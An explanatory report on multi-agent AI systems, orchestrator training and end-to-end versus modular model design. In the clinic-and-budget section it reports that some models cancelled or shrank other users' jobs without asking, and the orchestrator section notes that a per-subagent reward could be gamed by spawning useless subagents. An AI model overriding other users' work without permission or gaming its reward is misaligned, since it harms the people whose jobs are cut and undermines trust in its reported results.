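In the 80-agent teams, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Identical agents can also cause conflicts by making the same choices. In an early version of the test, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same branch name.

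Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided these conflicts by hardly working together. Git reports a conflict when two people change the same lines, so agents that keep to separate files will seldom see one. Their code may still be incompatible. If one agent writes the combat code and another writes the inventory code, both have to make the same assumptions about what a sword is and how to record that it has broken. Git will merge their files even if they don't. A high merge rate can therefore mean either that the agents coordinated well or that they left incompatibilities for someone else to fix when putting the whole game together.

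Sonnet 5's result is more encouraging because its agents merged most of their work even though they changed one another's files. Sonnet 5 was the newest of the five models but not the most capable, which suggests that this skill depends on training as well as general ability.

### One agent per user

In all these projects, the agents had a common goal. That changes when several people each send their own agent to use the same budget or calendar. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested such cases in 77 scenarios across four simulated environments:

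- **Token budget:** Between 4 and 16 researchers want to run jobs overnight, but the budget is too small for all of them.
- **Merge queue:** Four programmers want to fix and merge their changes before a deadline, but the machines that test the changes can't process them all in time.
- **Clinic:** Urgent patients need appointments on a full calendar, so the clinic has to move routine ones.
- **Personal assistants:** A group places a food order or makes a booking together, and one person has a particular request.

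Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent that received every user's requests with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another. The table shows results for two Claude models. Results are given as a share of the best possible outcome in the first two environments and as the share of patients handled successfully in the third.

| Environment | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent per user |
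|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth environment, the single agent honoured the particular request about twice as often as the team did, and OpenAI's models showed the same pattern.

The causes varied. With the token budget, many agents never did anything. As the number of users rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent. The teams also spent tokens on jobs they never finished. A few models instead repeatedly cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, which usually raised the group's score.

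In the clinic, when each patient gave all the facts in one call, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 96.8 percent of the time as a single agent and 92.8 percent as a team. When the facts arrived over several calls, the single agent succeeded 92.6 percent of the time and the team 56.9 percent. Missing information wasn't always the reason. When Opus 5 teams failed patients whose facts were scattered in this way, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80 percent of cases. Opus 5 teams also did worse with a message channel than without one, succeeding 69.5 percent of the time compared with 81.0 percent on the episodes run both ways. Agents without the channel could still read shared patient notes and the calendar, which may have been enough.

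The personal assistants had a simpler problem. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but it often placed the order before the request entered its context. The agent honoured the request 56 to 68 percent of the time when it was in context, and 19 to 36 percent when it was not.

The remedy differed by environment. For the token budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own, which improved results at every team size. A lead told to rank jobs by value brought groups of four and eight users above the single agent. In the merge queue, the team rose to 97 percent when every agent knew the release manager's priorities and the lead dropped the last change from the queue. For the clinic, the researchers told agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on facts from a relative and book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3 percent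 for Opus 5 and 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5. Both figures are above the single agent's, but the single agent didn't have these instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that the team is the better design.

Adding a lead didn't help with the group orders. Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes that Opus 5 teams had failed. The teams honoured the request in 45.5 percent of plain reruns and 47.4 percent of reruns in which only a lead could place the order. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the rate to 73.1 percent. That rule takes a few lines of ordinary code and works whether or not the agent is inclined to check its messages.

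A single agent serving many users also has limits. *Org-Agent* (2026) reports that an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o-mini lost 4.58 points for each additional user on a meeting task and 1.75 on a queue task, while a system designed for groups lost 1.67 and 0.35 on the same tasks. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, but any single agent has to fit everyone's requests into one context. It also needs everyone's permission, and people from different companies may be unwilling to give one agent access to their budgets and diaries. Paliskara and colleagues note that a shared workspace may have no one who can appoint a lead.

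### Training a model to lead a team

Developers can improve a team by rewriting its instructions, but Yan attributes some of the failures to training. For example, subagents rarely share discoveries that would help other subagents, because models haven't been trained in situations that require it. Several groups now train a model specifically to act as the orchestrator.

*SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as orchestrators, defines an agent swarm as a system in which one orchestrator creates subagents during the task. The orchestrator chooses each subagent's role, model, tools and starting context, and several subagents can run at once. In a fixed team, an engineer makes these choices beforehand.

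According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the best-documented commercial example is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many courses of action and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The orchestrator's possible actions include creating a subagent, calling a tool and writing an answer.

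If the orchestrator is rewarded only for a correct answer, it has no reason to finish sooner by dividing the work. If it is also rewarded for each subagent, it can collect that reward by creating subagents that do nothing useful. Moonshot addresses this with a measure called critical steps, which counts only the steps on the team's critical path. Suppose the orchestrator takes 5 steps, starts three subagents in parallel that take 10, 12 and 30 steps, and finishes with 5 more. The team has taken 62 steps, but only 40 are critical, because only the longest-running subagent counts. Adding an idle fourth subagent would leave the count at 40. Splitting the 30-step job into two parallel halves would reduce it to 25, or to 27 if arranging the split took the orchestrator two more steps.

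Moonshot reports that K2.5 can run up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and that its successor K2.6 can run 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. These numbers measure how large a team the orchestrator can manage, not how much better the team's results are than those of one agent with the same budget. Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

An orchestrator can also be smaller than the models it directs. *ParaManager*, the system in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), has 4 billion parameters and assigns work to three models with 20 to 30 billion. Its developers first trained it on 4,470 successful runs by a larger model and, where they had a choice, favoured runs that recovered from a tool failure. They then used reinforcement learning on 3,742 mathematics problems. They had excluded problems that a larger model got right in all eight attempts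 or wrong in all eight, because these reveal little about which decisions were good. The reward is easy to calculate for competition mathematics because a program can check the answers. This kind of training is hardest to apply to tasks such as a product launch or a fantasy game, which lack answers a program can check and on which teams currently do worst.

### What makes work divisible

One set of agents failed on Fermat's Last Theorem and another succeeded, so a task's subject doesn't determine whether a team can divide it. Much depends on how precisely someone can describe the parts. An agent can work alone on a part if the description includes everything it needs to know about the other parts, and the team can safely accept the result if it is easy to check. A Lean statement meets both conditions. A report of a software flaw comes close, because another agent can test it. Web research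 meets only the first, because no program can confirm that a summary left out nothing important. The fantasy game met neither, because its parts had to fit together in ways that nobody had written down and no automatic test could measure whether it was fun.

Tasks can also depend on one another through the resources they use. In the researchers' overnight jobs, any agent could have run its own job without reading another's. But the jobs competed for tokens, so the teams needed someone to decide which to leave out. The 100 agents that exhausted a single machine competed for memory and disk space in the same way. Adding machines solved that problem, but some resources can't be increased, such as the hours in a clinic's morning.

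Writing good descriptions takes work and requires understanding the whole project. Much of that work was done before the thousand-agent run began. In new software, the right way to divide the code may become clear only after someone has built part of it. Until then, the evidence better supports Yan's advice to keep one agent in charge of writing the code while others search and review.

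## Training one general model, separate parts or specialists

Most agent teams run on models that someone else trained. A company that trains its own models can also decide how to divide the work during training. It can train one network for the whole job, a separate network for each stage, or a specialist model for each kind of task.

### How a final error reaches every stage

Suppose a telephone assistant has a speech network, which turns the caller's voice x into an intermediate result z, and a reply network, which turns z into a reply y. A loss function L measures how bad the reply is. Training changes each weight in the direction that lowers L. For a weight w in the speech network, the chain rule of calculus gives that direction:

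∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂z · ∂z/∂w

The three factors measure how the reply affects the loss, how the intermediate result z affects the reply, and how the weight affects z. In end-to-end training, a bad reply therefore changes the speech network as well as the reply network. If a caller's hesitation matters to the reply, training tends to preserve it in z.

In staged training, the speech network has its own target, usually a correct transcript. Developers typically score transcripts by the share of words that are wrong, so leaving out "the" counts as much as leaving out "not", although only a missing "not" reverses the meaning. The final error can't correct this, because a tiny change in a weight normally leaves the chosen word the same, so ∂z/∂w is zero and the chain rule gives the speech network no gradient.

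Separate stages are easier to find training data for, because each needs examples only of its own input and output. Recordings with transcripts are far more available than recordings of callers paired with ideal spoken replies. OpenAI, for example, trained its Whisper transcription model on 680,000 hours of audio. Engineers can also read the transcript to see whether the assistant misheard the caller or reasoned badly, and they can replace the transcription model without retraining the rest. The speech-technology company Soniox notes that an audio-to-audio model may leave no transcript to check and ties the whole agent to one vendor.

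Go provides a strong example in favour of joint training. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a policy network that proposed moves and a value network that estimated who was winning. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used one network for both jobs. CSET reports that AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo after 72 hours of training, where AlphaGo had taken months, and beat it 100 games to 0.

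AlphaGo Zero also differed in other ways, such as learning without human games. But DeepMind separately tested combining the two networks and found that it added about 600 Elo points, enough to win about 97 percent of games against the two-network version. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting experts' moves. Go is unusually well suited to this kind of training because a program can play millions of games against itself and the winner is always clear.

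### Speech

ChatGPT's original voice mode was a chain of three models. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. OpenAI reported average delays of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. In May 2024, it introduced GPT-4o, a single model trained on text, images and audio, which could respond in 0.32 seconds on average. The language model in the old chain received only a transcript, without tone or background noise. *Speech-to-Speech Models* (Choudhary, 2026) lists emotion and the speaker's identity among the things a transcript loses.

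Those delays are for conversation, and both designs take longer when an assistant also has to use tools. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five audio models and a chain of Whisper, GPT-4o and a voice synthesiser on 100 recordings from 12 speakers. The speakers paused, hesitated and changed their minds while asking for things such as flights and refunds. To complete a task, a system had to make exactly the right tool calls with the right details.

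| System | Tasks completed | Tasks completed when the speaker corrected themselves | Seconds until the answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 58.8% | 6.89 | 96% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 35.3% | 4.25 | 78% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 47.1% | 7.26 | 92% |
| Chain of three models | 45% | 17.6% | 10.12 | 100% |
| Grok | 43% | 29.4% | 6.65 | 94% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 35.3% | 8.40 | 96% |

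The chain was the slowest system, but it completed more tasks than two of the audio models and was the only one that always answered. It did worst when speakers corrected themselves, as in "New York, actually, make that Boston". Its language model was from 2024, so the comparison mixes the effects of the design and an older model. Some of the delay is avoidable, and Soniox says that starting each stage before the previous one finishes removes most of it.

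Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, separated the design from the language model by building chains around the same language models that three of the audio models contain. Billa describes the possible advantage of hearing the audio as

I(A;Y) − I(T;Y)

where A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer. This is the information about the answer that the transcript loses. It should be near zero for a factual question and larger for detecting sarcasm.

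The audio model Ultravox and a chain that transcribes speech for a language model did equally well on common-sense questions when both used the same language model. When the chain used a different language model, it scored 79.3 percent, compared with 70.5 for Ultravox. With the same language model, the two systems also made similar mistakes. When both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time. In 81 percent of those cases the transcript was correct, so the error came from the language model rather than the handling of the audio.

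Billa also found the words of the transcript in the audio models' internal states, and showed that the models needed them to do the tasks. One reason may be that Ultravox wasn't trained end to end in the strict sense. Its developers joined an existing language model to the part of Whisper that processes sound. A system can therefore run as one network and still work much like the chain of separate models it replaced.

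There is little evidence that audio models do best when tone matters, though we would expect them to. The three open audio models scored between 30.2 and 43.6 percent at recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, while Billa's strongest chain scored 51.8 percent and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 51.9. Gemini had a clear lead only in detecting sarcasm, by 68.1 percent to 60.0.

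Studies disagree about whether noise hurts audio models more than chains. In Billa's test of whether a sentence was positive or negative, Gemini went from 2 points ahead of the strongest chain to 5.6 points behind when other voices were as loud as the speaker. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found the opposite when it compared the audio model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with a chain built on a nearly identical language model. The audio model gave the exact answer 5.5 percentage points more often across the noisy conditions, and its lead was greatest in severe noise. Both studies used Whisper in their chains. Whisper's training audio was mostly English, which may be why it coped better in Billa's tests than in Korean.

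In longer conversations, speaking can make a model worse at deciding what to say. *The Context Trap* (Tam, Chang and Chen, 2026) compared two ways of running the same models on 500 sales conversations. The model either heard and produced speech directly, or read and wrote text while separate models handled transcription and voice. A language model scored the replies out of 100 for how natural they were.

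| Model | Speech directly | Text, with separate speech models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Omni-3B | 28.9 | 73.7 |
| Qwen-Omni-7B | 68.2 | 82.7 |
| MiMo-Audio | 71.1 | 66.0 |

When the smallest model generated speech directly, its score fell from 51.4 to 23.9 within seven turns, although sound quality held steady. Its replies were repetitive and failed to account for what the customer had said earlier. Tam and colleagues conclude that end-to-end models consistently do worse, but MiMo-Audio is an exception on this measure.

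### Driving

A self-driving car must detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path, usually with several kinds of sensor. According to CSET, a manufacturer can either train a separate network for each kind of sensor and combine their predictions, or train one network on all the signals together.

Tesla and Wayve, a London company, are the best-known advocates of end-to-end driving. Version 12 of Tesla's driver-assistance software, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets with a network trained on millions of video clips. Wayve argues that a learned driving system can adapt to new cities and vehicles without the detailed maps that older systems need. Both companies expect training on more data to teach their systems to handle situations that programmers would otherwise have to anticipate one by one.

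Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, argues for separate parts. It objects that a network trained to imitate people also learns their common mistakes, such as rolling through stop signs. It also builds two systems that can each perceive the road alone, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If each system made a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and their errors were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Engineers could then test each system to a far lower standard than the whole car has to meet.

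Correlated errors weaken this argument considerably. If 1 percent of the camera system's errors coincided with an error in the other system, because of heavy rain or an unfamiliar object, both would fail together once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as if their errors were independent.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines the approaches. In 2024 its researchers published EMMA, a model based on Gemini that turns camera images directly into a planned path. Training it on planning, object detection and road layout together improved all three. But EMMA could handle only a few images at a time, used no radar or lidar and needed a lot of computation. The production system that Waymo described in December 2025 can be trained as a whole, with error signals passing back through all its stages, but it also produces readable lists of objects and road features. A separate layer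 checks the planned path.

Waymo has the strongest published safety record of the four. Over 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025, it reported 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. Tesla's published figures come mostly from cars with a person supervising, so they aren't comparable. Waymo's record doesn't show that its training method is better, because the companies also differ in sensors, maps and where their cars drive.

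### How skills help or interfere inside one set of weights

Training EMMA on three tasks together improved its performance on each, while training the small Qwen model to speak seems to have made it worse at conversation. Both effects can occur because a training step for one task changes weights that another task uses.

Let ∇L_A be the gradient for task A, the list of numbers that gives the effect of each weight on its loss. A training step of size η on task A changes the loss on task B by approximately

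−η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

The dot product multiplies the two tasks' gradients entry by entry and adds the results. In a network with two weights and a step size of 0.01, gradients of (3, 1) for task A and (2, −1) for task B give a product of 5, so a training step on A lowers B's loss by 0.05. If B's gradient is (−1, 1) instead, the product is −2, and the same step raises B's loss by 0.02.

Recognising a pedestrian and planning a path around one require much of the same information, so the gradients from the two tasks should often agree. Gradients are more likely to conflict when the same input calls for different behaviour, as when one model has to answer some questions immediately and reason at length about others.

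### Combined and separate reasoning models

In April 2025, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3, which let users switch between a thinking mode and a direct one. Three months later the team said it had "decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode" and that separate training would give the best quality (quoted in Nebius, 2025). Qwen's documentation described Instruct-only and Thinking-only models as "coming back". The team released the two versions of one medium-sized model on consecutive days (Willison, 2025, *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*).

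Junyang Lin, a member of the team, later explained the problem in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. Lin wrote that business customers wanted the direct model to be brief, cheap and exact about formatting, for jobs such as labelling and rewriting text, while a good thinking model has to use more tokens and explore alternatives. Unless the training data was carefully selected, a combined model became mediocre at both. Its thinking was bloated and indecisive, and its direct answers were less reliable and cost more.

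Other laboratories combined the modes. Anthropic introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a single model with optional extended thinking, and argued that reasoning should be an integrated ability. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's V3.1 also had both modes. A combined model needs only one set of weights in memory, and it can offer settings between the two modes. Qwen's original report, reproduced by newfacade, explains that a program can stop the thinking at a chosen length and the model will answer from its reasoning so far. The newsletter Interconnects judged in July 2025 that these savings in running a combined model didn't justify the difficulty of training one.

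Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the options directly in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*. From each of two base models, they trained a thinking model, a direct model and a combined one, with 80,000 examples each. The table shows accuracy and average answer length on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Base model and training | Thinking mode | Direct mode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate | 86.7%, 4,341 tokens | 53.1%, 430 tokens |
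| Qwen2.5-7B, combined | 86.1%, 4,539 tokens | 77.4%, 2,971 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B, separate | 85.5%, 4,079 tokens | 21.0%, 510 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B, combined | 72.2%, 6,152 tokens | 42.8%, 770 tokens |

The combined Qwen model is less of a bargain than its accuracy suggests because its direct answers are long. It was more accurate in direct mode because it hadn't stopped reasoning, and its answers were full of words such as "wait". A company using it to label a million messages would pay for about seven times as many tokens.

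Combining the modes left thinking unharmed only in Qwen, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it does no harm. Llama lost 13 points on MATH500, and on the harder AIME24 problems it fell from 40.7 to 10.0 percent. Interference may not be the only cause, since the combined models had only about 44,000 thinking examples.

Better training reduces the problem. Wang and colleagues used more data, drew the examples for the two modes from different questions and taught the thinking mode first. On MATH500, these changes cut the average direct answer from 1,085 tokens to 585 without lowering accuracy in either mode.

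In *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 1,500 thinking examples and between 375 and 6,000 direct ones. From the fewest direct examples to the most, accuracy on hard problems in thinking mode fell from 22.4 to 19.9 percent, while accuracy on easy problems in direct mode rose from 68.5 to 70.1 percent. The number of thinking examples stayed constant, so a shortage of them couldn't explain the drop. The experiment shows a small conflict between the two modes, but it covers only mathematics and one small model.

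The split at Qwen didn't last. Qwen's later documentation lists Qwen3.5 as a hybrid model that lets users turn off thinking for individual requests. Lin still considers a combined model the right goal, if it can vary its effort smoothly and decide for itself how much to use.

### Routers

A developer with separate models can leave the choice between them to the user or build a router. Let p be the chance that a model answers a request correctly, c its cost and v the value of a correct answer. A simple router estimates p for each model and picks the one with the largest

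vp − c

Suppose a correct answer is worth $1, and each request costs 1 cent to run on a small model and 10 cents on a large one. On an easy request, where the small model is right 90 percent of the time and the large one 95 percent, the small model has the higher expected value after costs, $0.89 compared with $0.85. On a hard request, where they are right 30 and 80 percent of the time, the large model is better, at $0.70 compared with $0.29. The router has to estimate these chances before either model has answered, usually from the wording of the request and records of similar ones.

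If 800 of every 1,000 requests are easy, sending everything to the large model costs $100 and perfect routing costs $28. A router that misjudges a tenth of each kind costs $33.40, still about two thirds less than using only the large model. But it makes 80 people wait for a large model they didn't need, and it sends 20 hard questions to a smaller model that usually gets them wrong. The operator can see the wasted money on the bill but may not notice the poor answers.

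Another option is to try the small model first and pass a request to the large one only when the answer is wrong, which requires a way to recognise wrong answers. With a perfect check, the small model would try all 1,000 requests for $10 and the large model would redo the 80 easy and 140 hard ones it got wrong for $22, for a total of $32. Switching models during a long conversation adds to the cost, because the new model can't use the old one's cache and has to process everything again.

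#### GPT-5's router

OpenAI made routing a central part of ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included when users switched models themselves. It also said it planned to combine the two models' abilities in a single model in the near future.

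At launch, the router failed for part of a day, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. OpenAI had also removed its older models from ChatGPT without notice. Willison (2025) reported that, after complaints, OpenAI made GPT-4o available to all paying users again within days. A router can displease users even when it picks the most accurate model, because they may prefer another model's manner.

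In September, OpenAI began testing the router for a different purpose. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison that the system might move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a reasoning model, one message at a time. ChatGPT would say which model was active only if the user asked.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Their default became the fast GPT-5.2 Instant, and dev.ua's *OpenAI is removing the automatic model selection system in ChatGPT* explains that they had to choose a reasoning model themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026).

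Accounts differ on why OpenAI rolled back the router for free users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents the change as a way to save money. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a brief summary of news coverage, reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and that the number of daily ChatGPT users fell as a result. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* likewise attributes the rollback to people's expectation that a faster answer is a better one.

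Both explanations are plausible. If a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as a quick one, a rise from 1 to 7 percent increases the average cost of a message by about half. The router may also have correctly selected the questions that needed more reasoning but made people wait longer than they were willing to. In the formula above, this error corresponds to leaving the user's time out of c.

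### Turning specialists back into one model

A laboratory can also train specialists separately and then combine them into one model, so that users don't need a router. One method is distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs.

DeepSeek built V3.2, released in December 2025, this way. From one base model, it trained specialists in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. This let it train each specialist with rewards suited to its field. It then used the specialists to generate the training examples for the general model. DeepSeek reported that the general model was only slightly worse than the specialists at first, and that further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

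Distillation can also work better than training a smaller model directly. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on answers from its much larger R1, and the student solved 72.6 percent of the AIME 2024 problems. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to a model of the same size, that model solved 47.0 percent. However, distillation requires a strong teacher, and the student can learn the teacher's mistakes along with its skills.

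Merging combines the weights directly. If several specialists start from the same weights θ₀ and specialist i ends with θᵢ, the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

where λᵢ determines how much of each specialist's training to keep. Cohere used merging for Command A in 2025, with six specialists covering code, safety, retrieval, mathematics, languages and long documents. Teams could train them in parallel. Cohere merged the specialists after each of two stages of training, then trained the merged model further.

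The formula also shows how merging can shrink or cancel a specialist's changes. With six specialists and equal shares, each λ is one sixth. If the mathematics specialist raised a weight by 0.06 and the others didn't change it, the weight rises by only 0.01 in the merged model. If another specialist lowered the same weight by 0.06, the two changes cancel. Developers can try other shares in minutes, without a new training run, but a larger share for mathematics may weaken something else. The specialists must also have the same architecture and normally the same starting point. Distillation has neither restriction, because the student learns from text, but it takes compute to generate the text and train on it.

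The teacher can also be a multi-component system, such as one that samples many programs from a model and tests each one. A developer can keep the programs that pass and train the next model on them. That model may then solve more of the problems on the first attempt. Without the tests, the developer would be training the model on its own errors.

CSET calls the broader pattern system-to-model innovation. Its examples include AlphaGo Zero and chain-of-thought, which began as an instruction in the prompt before OpenAI used reinforcement learning to build it into o1. A third example, OneGen, uses one model both to find documents and to write answers from them, where earlier systems needed two. OneGen performed competitively, but as of July 2025, CSET had found no evidence that it was widely adopted.

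Building a technique into the model removes a component that someone would have to maintain, but doesn't always make answers cheaper. CSET cites an illustration by OpenAI's Noam Brown, in which raising the cost of a query from 1 cent to 15 cents improves a model as much as raising its training budget from $1 billion to $10 billion. The extra 14 cents per query would use up the $9 billion saved on training after about 64 billion queries, or roughly two months for a service answering a billion such queries a day.

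It also makes the technique harder to change. An engineer can add a document to a search index in seconds, but has to retrain the model to change a fact stored in its weights. CSET therefore expects single models to be more efficient and compound systems to be easier to extend. OneGen keeps its documents outside the weights for this reason, and so does Cohere's Command R family. Cohere trained those models to work with a separate retriever and cite what it finds, which improves the model as a component but doesn't replace the rest of the system.

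## Effects on teams, testing and maintenance in a laboratory

When a developer moves a technique from a separate component into a model's weights, the people who maintain it have to work differently. A team can update its own search index on any day, but to improve one skill of a general model it has to wait for the next training run and share that run with every other team. Software engineers have debated this kind of choice since the 1960s, and their best-known arguments favour separate parts.

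### The classic case for modules

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small program among programmers. The program takes lines of text and prints an alphabetical index in which each line appears once for each of its words, rotated so that word comes first. For example, the line "Refund for francs" would also appear as "for francs Refund" and "francs Refund for".

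The usual division followed the order of processing, with separate parts to read the lines, rotate them, sort them and print them. These parts shared tables in memory, so a change in how the program stored characters required changing every part. In Parnas's alternative, one module stored the lines, and the others called it to get, say, the third character of the second word. The same change then affected only that module.

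Parnas concluded that each module should hide a design decision that is likely to change. He expected this to let separate groups work with little need to talk, let engineers rewrite one module without touching the others, and let readers understand the system one module at a time. He described a module as a "responsibility assignment", so dividing the program also divides the work among people. His main evidence was one small program, which a good programmer could write in a week or two, and he called his judgment about ease of understanding subjective. He also reported that dividing a language translator by the same rule had produced a design that suited both a compiler, which translates a whole program before it runs, and several kinds of interpreter, which translate it as it runs. Developers often divide AI pipelines by processing step, into retrieving, ranking and writing, which Parnas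 advised against.

In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), Melvin Conway argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication. If two parts of a system exchange data, their designers must have agreed on how, so the structure of the system resembles the pattern of communication among its designers. In Conway's example, an organisation assigned five people to one compiler and three to another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three. Conway later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the article because he hadn't proved his thesis. If he was right, a laboratory with a retrieval team and a safety team will tend to build a separate retriever and a separate safety filter, whether or not that is the best design.

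Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, in *Design Rules* (2000), treated the freedom to replace one part as an option whose value can be estimated. Suppose an assistant consists of a retriever and a writing model, and a new version of each is equally likely to raise the assistant's score by one point or lower it by one. If the laboratory must accept or reject both together, it gains two points a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of half a point. If it can decide on each separately, it gains an average of half a point from each, or one point in total.

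This calculation assumes that a new retriever has the same effect whichever writing model reads its results, but when the components are trained, the effect often depends on the writing model.

### Why trained components are hard to separate

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) summed up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Technical debt is the future maintenance work a team takes on when it builds something quickly. The paper describes the experience of engineers at Google and doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

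Programmers who use a conventional module rely on its specification. A trained model's behaviour comes from its data, and the next model in the chain adapts to whatever the first one produces, including its mistakes. For example, a fraud model trained on a risk score that is always ten points too high learns to compensate. If the score's owners later correct the error, the fraud model still compensates and starts to miss fraud.

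The owners of a score may not know that a fraud model uses it. Sculley and colleagues call such a model an undeclared consumer, because its developers took the score from a log or shared file without telling anyone. The owners can protect users by keeping a frozen version of the score until every user has tested the new one. The frozen version gradually goes out of date, though, and somebody has to maintain both versions.

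Improving a model's results on its own test can make a model that depends on it worse, even after the dependent model is retrained. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) call this a self-defeating improvement in *Fixes That Fail*. They showed how it can happen in simple constructed systems and also observed it in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of images.

Improving one model can make the whole system worse if that model's test doesn't measure what the next model needs. An image model that gets better at separating cats from dogs may represent all dogs alike, which removes the information a second model needs to identify breeds. In other cases, the first model's output is better but harder to use. The second model may be too simple to use it, or may need more training examples than its developers have.

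Two components that feed a third can also become too similar. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 percent of faulty answers, and their misses are independent, so only 1 percent of faulty answers get past both. An engineer then improves the second checker so that it misses only 5 percent, but the first checker misses all of those too. The second checker now misses half as many faulty answers when tested alone, but the pair lets through 5 percent instead of 1 percent.

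### A better retriever and worse answers

Suppose the online shop's support assistant finds 40 passages in the help pages and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. The shop then replaces its keyword search with one that compares meanings.

*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested two such retrievers on a collection of factual questions. With 40 passages, recall was 0.73 for the keyword retriever and 0.90 for the meaning-based one. If we treat recall as the chance that the right passage is among the 40, the shop can expect to find it for 90 percent of questions with the meaning-based retriever, instead of 73 percent with the keyword one.

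The rest of the calculation uses invented figures. Suppose the language model answers correctly 80 percent of the time when it has the right passage, and never when it doesn't.

| | Right passage found | Correct answer when found | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 73% | 80% | 58.4% |
| Search by meaning, as the shop hoped | 90% | 80% | 72.0% |
| Search by meaning, with more misleading passages | 90% | 60% | 54.0% |

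The third row is possible because the wrong passages the new retriever finds can be more convincing. For a question about refunds in Switzerland, the keyword search might return a page on Swiss delivery times, which the model can easily ignore. The new retriever, which searches by meaning, might return last year's Swiss refund policy. The assistant gets worse overall if the middle figure drops below about 65 percent.

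Jin and colleagues found this effect in four models from 2024. With the stronger retriever, accuracy rose as they added passages and then fell sharply or levelled off. With the weaker one, it generally kept rising or fell slightly. In a separate test, they gave three models one correct passage and a varying number of wrong ones, and wrong passages from stronger retrievers reduced accuracy more. The decline was steeper with the better retriever, but these results don't show that it gave worse answers at every number of passages.

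*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu et al., 2025) found that the irrelevant passages among the top five results were more distracting on average after a reranker, a component that reorders retrieved passages by relevance, was added. To measure how distracting a passage was, the study gave models an irrelevant passage, told them to say so if it didn't contain the answer, and estimated the probability that they answered anyway. The tests used open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and stronger models may resist distraction better.

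The shop might recover its gain by passing the language model 10 passages instead of 40. But the team that runs the model may control that setting, while the retrieval team sees only that its own score has gone up.

### One release under each design

Suppose eight teams in a laboratory each have an improvement ready for the next release. The table lists the work each design would require. The entries follow from how the designs work, and published measurements cover only some rows.

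| Work | One general model | Several components |
|---|---|---|
| Training | One run on a mix of data that all teams share | A run for each changed part, and perhaps for parts that depend on it |
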